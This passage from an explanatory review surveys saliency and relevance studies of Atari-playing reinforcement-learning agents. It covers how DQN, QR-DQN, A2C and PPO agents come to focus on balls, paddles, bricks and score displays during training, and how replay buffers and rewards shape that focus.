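| A2C and PPO | 400 | 20% | Almost none |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | Loss of most of the score |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | Loss of most of the score |

QR-DQN scored about the same as A2C and PPO but had a very different profile, so skill doesn't explain the difference in profiles. The recolouring test also links the profiles to behaviour. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms. The DQN and QR-DQN agents therefore relied on how the bricks looked, although the test doesn't show what they used the bricks for.

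Beylier and colleagues repeated the comparison using gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation in Breakout and Space Invaders, with five agents per algorithm. The algorithms still had different profiles, but the exact shares depended on which of these methods they used to measure focus.

"Algorithm" here means a learning rule together with its usual settings. For example, the PPO agents had a discount factor of 0.98 and the others 0.99. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the discount factor alone can affect focus. Replay buffer size can too. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a store of past play, called a replay buffer, and Beylier and colleagues varied its size from 100 to one million steps, with three agents for each size. The bricks' share of the saliency was around 25 per cent with small buffers and around 60 per cent with large ones. Small buffers also made DQN agents less sensitive to recoloured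 bricks, with a weaker effect on QR-DQN. Changing the buffer size moved the profile most of the way from one family of algorithms to the other.

The rewards also affect what an agent focuses on. Beylier and colleagues built two versions of Pong with a second ball. In one version, the agent got nothing for hitting the second ball, and in the other it gained a point for each hit and lost one for each miss. They trained 50 A2C agents on each version and found *R* = 0.97 between the two groups. The agents focused mostly on the original ball when only that ball earned points, and mostly on the second ball when both did. When an agent could reach only one of the balls, it usually went for the one with more saliency, and swapping the colours did not change this preference. However, the versions also differed in whether the second ball bounced off the opponent's paddle or passed through it.

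### What can be compared between games

Profiles from different games can't be compared object by object. Beylier and colleagues labelled these objects:

| Game | Player's figure | Other objects | Displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle | Ball, opponent's paddle | Both scores |
| Breakout | Paddle | Ball, bricks | Score |
| Space Invaders | Ship | Shots, aliens, hiding spots | Score |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Ms. Pac-Man | Ghosts, fruit | Lives, score |

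One could compare objects with similar roles, such as the player's figure, but the figure's share also depends on its size and on which other objects have labels. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pellets are a main source of points but have no label, so the labelled objects' shares add up to 100 per cent without them. Remaining lives have no label in Breakout, so these profiles could not show the focus on lives that Guo and colleagues describe.

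Relationships that make sense in any game are easier to compare. In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different ones, and focus changed in similar ways across algorithms early in training. Longer horizons shifted focus towards displays in both Breakout and Seaquest. The difference between policy and value maps also recurs across games and types of agent.

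Guo and colleagues looked for another such relationship in agents trained with six other algorithms, including DQN, A2C and two that evolve networks instead of using reinforcement learning. Agents with higher scores tended to have maps more like human gaze. The correlation averaged 0.631 over five games, ranging from 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.298 in Frostbite, where it was not statistically significant. They cut off the score display before comparing the maps because agents such as DQN tend to focus on it. This made the comparison fairer but also removed a known difference between the algorithms.

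Some patterns recur only within one game. In Seaquest, Nikulin and colleagues saw an agent's attention gather around the oxygen bar as the air ran low, after which the submarine rose to refill. Guo and colleagues, using different networks and methods, found that their agents also focused on the empty bar just before losing a life, but did not surface in time.

The older saliency videos are less suitable for comparing games. Greydanus and colleagues examined only one strong agent per game, so a difference between two games could also come from differences between training runs. Distinguishing game effects from training-run effects requires several seeds per game and a question that applies to every game, such as whether displays are more salient in value maps than in policy maps.

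## How focus changes during training

If trained DQN and PPO agents focus on different things in Breakout, the difference must have arisen during training. To find out when, researchers save checkpoints and make a saliency map for each one. Beylier and colleagues know of only two earlier studies that measured such changes systematically: *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, and the comparison with human gaze by Guo and colleagues. Work before those two studies showed the changes only in pictures.

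### The first pictures

Greydanus and colleagues compared checkpoints of their A3C agents taken ten million frames apart, from the untrained network to the fully trained one. They made the saliency maps on frames from games that fully trained agents had played.

The early maps for Breakout and Space Invaders were diffuse. In Breakout, the policy map later marked the ball and paddle, while the value map marked the upper left corner, where a tunnel would be valuable. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents focused on the shield in front of the ship and seemed to spray bullets upwards without aiming. Later agents seemed to aim, even at the high-value ship at the top of the screen. In Pong, the focus shifted only slightly towards the ball.

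These are a few chosen frames from one agent per game, and the checkpoints are far apart. Beylier and colleagues later found that most changes in focus happen early in training, so much of the development may have happened between the first two checkpoints.

### Ball, paddle and tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues plotted the agent's changing focus as curves instead of showing it in pictures. They trained a DQN agent on Breakout six times, for 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates each, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They then recorded 2,000 frames of play by a fully trained network and picked 500 from early in the game and 500 from late. They ran every checkpoint on these same frames.

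They used LRP to explain the score of each network's preferred action, and calculated a relative relevance for each object:

*r* = (relevance on the object / total relevance in the frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object).

If the ball covers 0.5 per cent of the frame and receives 5 per cent of the relevance, *r* is 10, so its pixels receive ten times the average relevance. Dividing by the total relevance corrects for the higher outputs of better-trained networks. The values of *r* for several objects can also rise together, at the expense of the background, which is impossible for shares that add up to 100 per cent.

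The "tunnel" consisted of the pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall where the bricks were already gone. The ball was counted only while it was below the wall.

Relevance on the ball rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well. Relevance on the paddle rose a few epochs later. After about 40 epochs, the agents began trying to dig tunnels, and relevance on the tunnel increased until about epoch 80 and then stayed nearly constant.

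Lapuschkin and colleagues explain this order by how directly each object is linked to reward. The ball's position and direction indicate whether a point or a lost ball is imminent, and a network can learn this without controlling anything. The paddle affects the reward only by keeping the ball in play, and a tunnel brings reward later still. This explanation fits how DQN learns, since its action scores predict reward, but the researchers did not test it by changing when rewards arrive.

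The changes in focus went along with a change in the action scores. To measure how much the choice of action mattered at each moment, they calculated

Δ*q* = (*q*_max − *q*_min)/*q*_max,

where *q*_max and *q*_min are the highest and lowest action scores. After two epochs, Δ*q* fluctuated strongly with no clear pattern. Peaks appeared after 20 epochs. After 200, it was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the paddle had to act. The network had therefore learned when its choice mattered as well as which objects did.

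Even after long training, when the agent lost a ball late in the game with its paddle off centre, it failed to press the button that launches a new one. Without the 10 per cent of moves that were random, the game stalled for good. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the agent had learned to press the button in the early stages of a game but rarely met the situation later on.

After long training on Video Pinball, relevance was concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer included the flippers. This matched the agent's play, in which it never used the flippers and steered the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty.

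### Network depth and replay memory

Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained two other networks on Breakout, one with an earlier DQN design and one with a reduced version of the standard design.

| Network | Image layers | Layers after them | Ball and paddle | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 2 | Early | Rises until about epoch 80 |
| Earlier design | 2 | 2 | About 5 epochs later | Rises in two stages, to a higher level |
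| Reduced | 3 | 1 | Very early | Never becomes important |

The reduced network learned to follow the ball with its paddle but returned only three out of four balls and stayed below human level. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the image layers determine how quickly a network picks out the objects and that the layers after them are needed for strategy.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth, because the earlier design also has fewer filters in each image layer. An agent that misses every fourth ball will also rarely see a nearly finished tunnel in training, so the reduced network may have had too few examples to learn a tunnel's value, whatever its capacity.

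The size of the replay memory, or replay buffer, also affected the tunnel phase. With a memory of 50,000 steps, focus on the tunnel started earlier and grew more gradually than with one million, but it remained weaker. With five million, it started later, rose more abruptly and ended stronger. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that a large memory keeps the clumsy games of early training for longer, which delays the shift, while a small one cannot hold enough skilled play for the agent to learn the strategy well.

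The tunnel phase disappeared when Lapuschkin and colleagues used gradient maps. The gradients were strongest around the ball instead of on it, and the tunnel had no weight in any agent's map. The researchers regard this as a weakness of gradients.

LRP may also assign the tunnel some relevance that belongs to the bricks beside it. Cleared bricks leave black pixels, which would normally receive no relevance because their value is zero. The researchers therefore used a special rule for the first layer, which spreads each neuron's relevance over every pixel its filter covers, regardless of their values. The filters are 8 pixels wide and a brick is only about 4 pixels wide at this resolution, so one filter can cover both the tunnel and neighboring bricks. The rise in the tunnel's relevance during training still reflects a change in the network, because the frames stayed the same, but it could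 be a growing response to the edge of the wall. Filling in the gap and measuring how the action scores changed would have helped to settle this.

### Becoming more like human gaze

At several points in training, Guo and colleagues mapped which parts of their standard frames PPO agents relied on, then compared the maps with predicted human gaze. Averaged over six games, the correlation rose from 0.170 for untrained networks to 0.320 after training.

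The untrained networks' correlation with human gaze is above zero because even random weights respond to conspicuous parts of the image, and people tend to look at some of the same places. To separate this effect from learning, Guo and colleagues used two control models, one marking motion between consecutive frames and the other marking places that stand out in colour, brightness or edge orientation. Early in training, the agents' maps were relatively similar to the map of conspicuous features. By the end, they were more like human gaze than like either control.

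The similarity to human gaze also tracked the game score. For each game, Guo and colleagues correlated the score with the similarity across checkpoints, and did the same for the controls:

| Game | Human gaze | Motion | Conspicuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.641 | −0.661 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.765 | −0.078 |
| Frostbite | 0.791 | −0.087 | 0.688 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.819 | −0.586 |
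| Seaquest | 0.824 | −0.116 | −0.653 |
| Average | 0.813 | 0.404 | −0.258 |

The average result is much stronger for human gaze than for motion, but most of that gap comes from Frostbite and Seaquest. In Breakout the two are practically equal, so the result there could simply mean that the agents came to focus on things that move. With Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average for human gaze is similar, at 0.790, compared with 0.251 for motion. According to the paper's main text, the correlations with human gaze are significant in every game, but by this second measure Breakout (p = 0.054) and Frostbite (p = 0.056) narrowly miss the usual threshold.

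In some games, the maps' similarity to human gaze did not rise steadily. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps first became less like human gaze and then more like it. In Freeway, similarity fell slightly at the end of training, when the agents also began to focus on the chicken's starting point.

Guo and colleagues call small changes in similarity "reliable predictors of performance change", which fairly describes the correlation but doesn't show that better focus made the agents more skilful. Scores and similarity both tend to rise during training, so they would be correlated across checkpoints even if neither affected the other. Better play could also change an agent's focus, because a more skilful agent reaches new situations and learns from them. The statistics are based on only ten checkpoints per game.

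Montezuma's Revenge is missing from the table because the agents never scored in it, so no correlation could be calculated. Their maps still became more like human gaze and began to highlight the enemy at the bottom of the screen. More human-like focus is therefore not enough to raise the score, at least in a game where rewards are this hard to reach.

A stronger test would be to change what an agent focuses on and observe the effect on learning. Guo and colleagues propose using human gaze to guide agents towards the right objects early in training. If these agents learned faster than agents guided towards equally small but irrelevant areas, their focus would be a likely cause.

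### Four algorithms in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues followed ten agents per algorithm through training and found the same early development in A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. In Breakout, the bricks and the score display quickly lost saliency, while the ball and the agent's paddle gained it, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Early development was also broadly similar across the algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, although A2C agents in Pong focused more on the opponent's score at first than the others did.

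The early rise in focus on the ball and paddle agrees with the results of Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used only DQN. Both groups found that a network can respond to the right objects before it has learned how to act on them, so a checkpoint with a low score may already have learned a good deal.

The algorithms then diverged. In DQN and QR-DQN, the bricks regained saliency until they reached their final share of about 60 per cent, while in A2C and PPO they stayed at around 20 per cent. Beylier and colleagues ran their recolouring test every million training steps, with each agent playing ten games with and without the change. They measured the effect as

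Δ*r* = (*r*_recoloured − *r*_original)/*r*_original,

where *r* is the average reward. A fall from 400 points to 20 gives −0.95. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δ*r* approached −1 during training, while for A2C and PPO it stayed near 0.

This is better evidence than the maps alone, because it tracks both focus and reliance during training. It is less informative for the earliest checkpoints, because an agent that normally scores 2 points but scores 1 has a Δ*r* of −0.5, which could easily be chance.

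### Why the bricks come back

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer explains the difference between the algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN can train on the same stored event many times, so a rare but informative event, such as a particular pattern of bricks, may have a large influence on what they learn. A2C and PPO have no replay buffer. Agents with small buffers focused less on the bricks, which fits this explanation.

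But a smaller buffer both reduces the repetition of rare events and keeps the training data closer to the agent's current play, as in A2C and PPO, so either change could explain its effect. Deleting the rare brick patterns from a large buffer would help distinguish the two explanations. Buffer size also had a weaker effect on QR-DQN's sensitivity to recolouring, so Beylier and colleagues think other factors contribute to that sensitivity.

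Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a larger memory led to more focus on the tunnel, which is in the same part of the screen as the bricks. The two findings may describe the same development. Beylier and colleagues labelled objects that don't move by their fixed position, so their "bricks" may include gaps where bricks used to be. Recolouring the wall doesn't settle whether the remaining bricks or the gaps matter, because it also changes the contrast between them.

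DQN ended with half as many points as the other algorithms. It was also the only one in which focus on the bricks rose early, at about the time its score levelled off. Two results make it doubtful that DQN scored less because the bricks drew its focus away from the ball. QR-DQN ended with the same focus on the bricks and scored twice as much, and DQN agents with different buffer sizes had similar scores although they differed in how much they focused on the bricks.

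DQN and QR-DQN both used a buffer of 100,000 steps in the main comparison, so buffer size doesn't explain DQN's lower score either. They differed in other settings, including the learning rate and the number of examples per update, and in what they predict. Any of these differences could have lowered DQN's score.

### Three versions of Pong

Beylier and colleagues also tracked focus during training in three versions of their own Pong game. The first has one ball, the second adds a ball that earns no points, and in the third both balls earn points.

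They followed ten A2C agents in each version. In all three, focus developed in the same order:

1. the displayed scores
2. the ball or balls
3. the opponent's paddle
4. the agent's own paddle.

Focus on the agent's paddle increased late, at about the time the agents began to play better. At first the profiles differed little between objects that look alike, such as the two balls, but the differences became clearer during training.

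The displays may get the most focus early in training partly because they are conspicuous, since even untrained networks respond to conspicuous objects. The third step could be another case of a duplicate cue, because the opponent is programmed to stay level with the first ball.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed the agent's late focus on the paddle in Breakout to the paddle's delayed effect on the reward. If that delay were the only cause, the agent should focus on the paddle earlier in the third version, where touching the second ball earns a point immediately, but the order was the same. Learning to use the paddle may take longer than learning to predict from the ball because the agent has to connect its own moves with what follows. The comparison is not exact, since the game and the algorithm both differ.

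At the end of training, the agents still focused partly on the unrewarded ball in the second version. Beylier and colleagues see this as misplaced focus on an irrelevant object. However, an agent could use the unrewarded ball to locate the other one until either ball hits a paddle. Both start in the middle of the screen and move at the same speed in the same horizontal direction, one upwards and one downwards, so their heights mirror each other.

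In a test of 20 trained agents per version, the agents usually went for the ball with more saliency. Each agent faced 100 situations in which both balls reached its side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still sometimes chose it.

This agreement between saliency and choice is good evidence that the profiles are related to play, but weaker evidence that focus determines choice, because the rewards differed between versions and could have shaped both focus and choice. Comparing agents within one version would remove this problem. If focus determines choice, agents with more residual focus on the unrewarded ball should hit it more often.

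Changing the speed of the game also shifted the agents' focus. When the ball moved faster but the paddles did not, agents took about four million steps to learn instead of three million, and by the end their own paddle had more saliency than the opponent's. The objects looked the same, so their size or colour can't explain the shift. Beylier and colleagues think the agent needed to position its paddle more precisely. However, they trained only three agents per setting.

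### The 2024 version

In their earlier paper, Beylier and colleagues studied the same three versions of Pong using the older, per-pixel profile and frames from an agent's own play. Focus again developed in similar phases across versions, and focus on the agent's paddle came late, as the score rose. This part of the sequence therefore doesn't depend on how they combined the pixels or chose the frames. They selected the periods of rising scores by eye, so the timing is approximate.

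The preference for the second ball was less stable. Agents that earned points from both balls preferred the second one only slightly in the 2024 profiles, but clearly in the later ones.

The 2024 paper also includes a test of the score displays, which these agents focused on more than agents in the other versions did. The researchers gave 50 agents the same 100 two-ball situations with every combination of 0 to 20 points for the opponent and 0 to 40 for the agent. Changing only the displayed scores influenced which ball the agents chose. One group mostly went for the first ball until their own score approached 40, near the end of the game, and then tended to choose the second. Another group's choice depended on whether the opponent had more or fewer than 10 points.

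The agents relied on the displays, but agents with the same training used them in different ways. An average profile of all 50 agents would hide these differences. The researchers standardised each agent's choices before grouping them, which makes the patterns easier to compare but doesn't show how large the effects were.

Beylier and colleagues later applied their method to simulated arms with muscles. They found that an agent learning to park a remote-control car shifted its focus from the sense of its joints and muscles to vision as the reward came to depend on parking.

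### Do other saliency methods agree?

When Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout and Space Invaders measurements with other saliency methods, the shares generally changed over time in the same way, although their exact values varied. With every method, DQN and QR-DQN focused strongly on the bricks. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more saliency in A2C and PPO than the other methods did, perhaps because its averaging spreads saliency from the ball or the score display into the wall. The contrast between the algorithms is therefore more reliable than the figures of 60 and 20 per cent.

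In Pong, every method showed that the trained agents preferred the same ball, though LRP showed the difference most clearly. These repeats covered only fully trained agents, so the evidence for the order in which agents came to focus on the objects still comes only from LRP.

The gradient maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues did not highlight the tunnel, but those of Beylier and colleagues showed the return to the bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues took gradients of the network's output and looked at the cleared pixels, whereas Beylier and colleagues took gradients of the last hidden layer and looked at the bricks as a whole. The last hidden layer may respond strongly to the wall even if a small change to a cleared pixel barely affects the score of any action.
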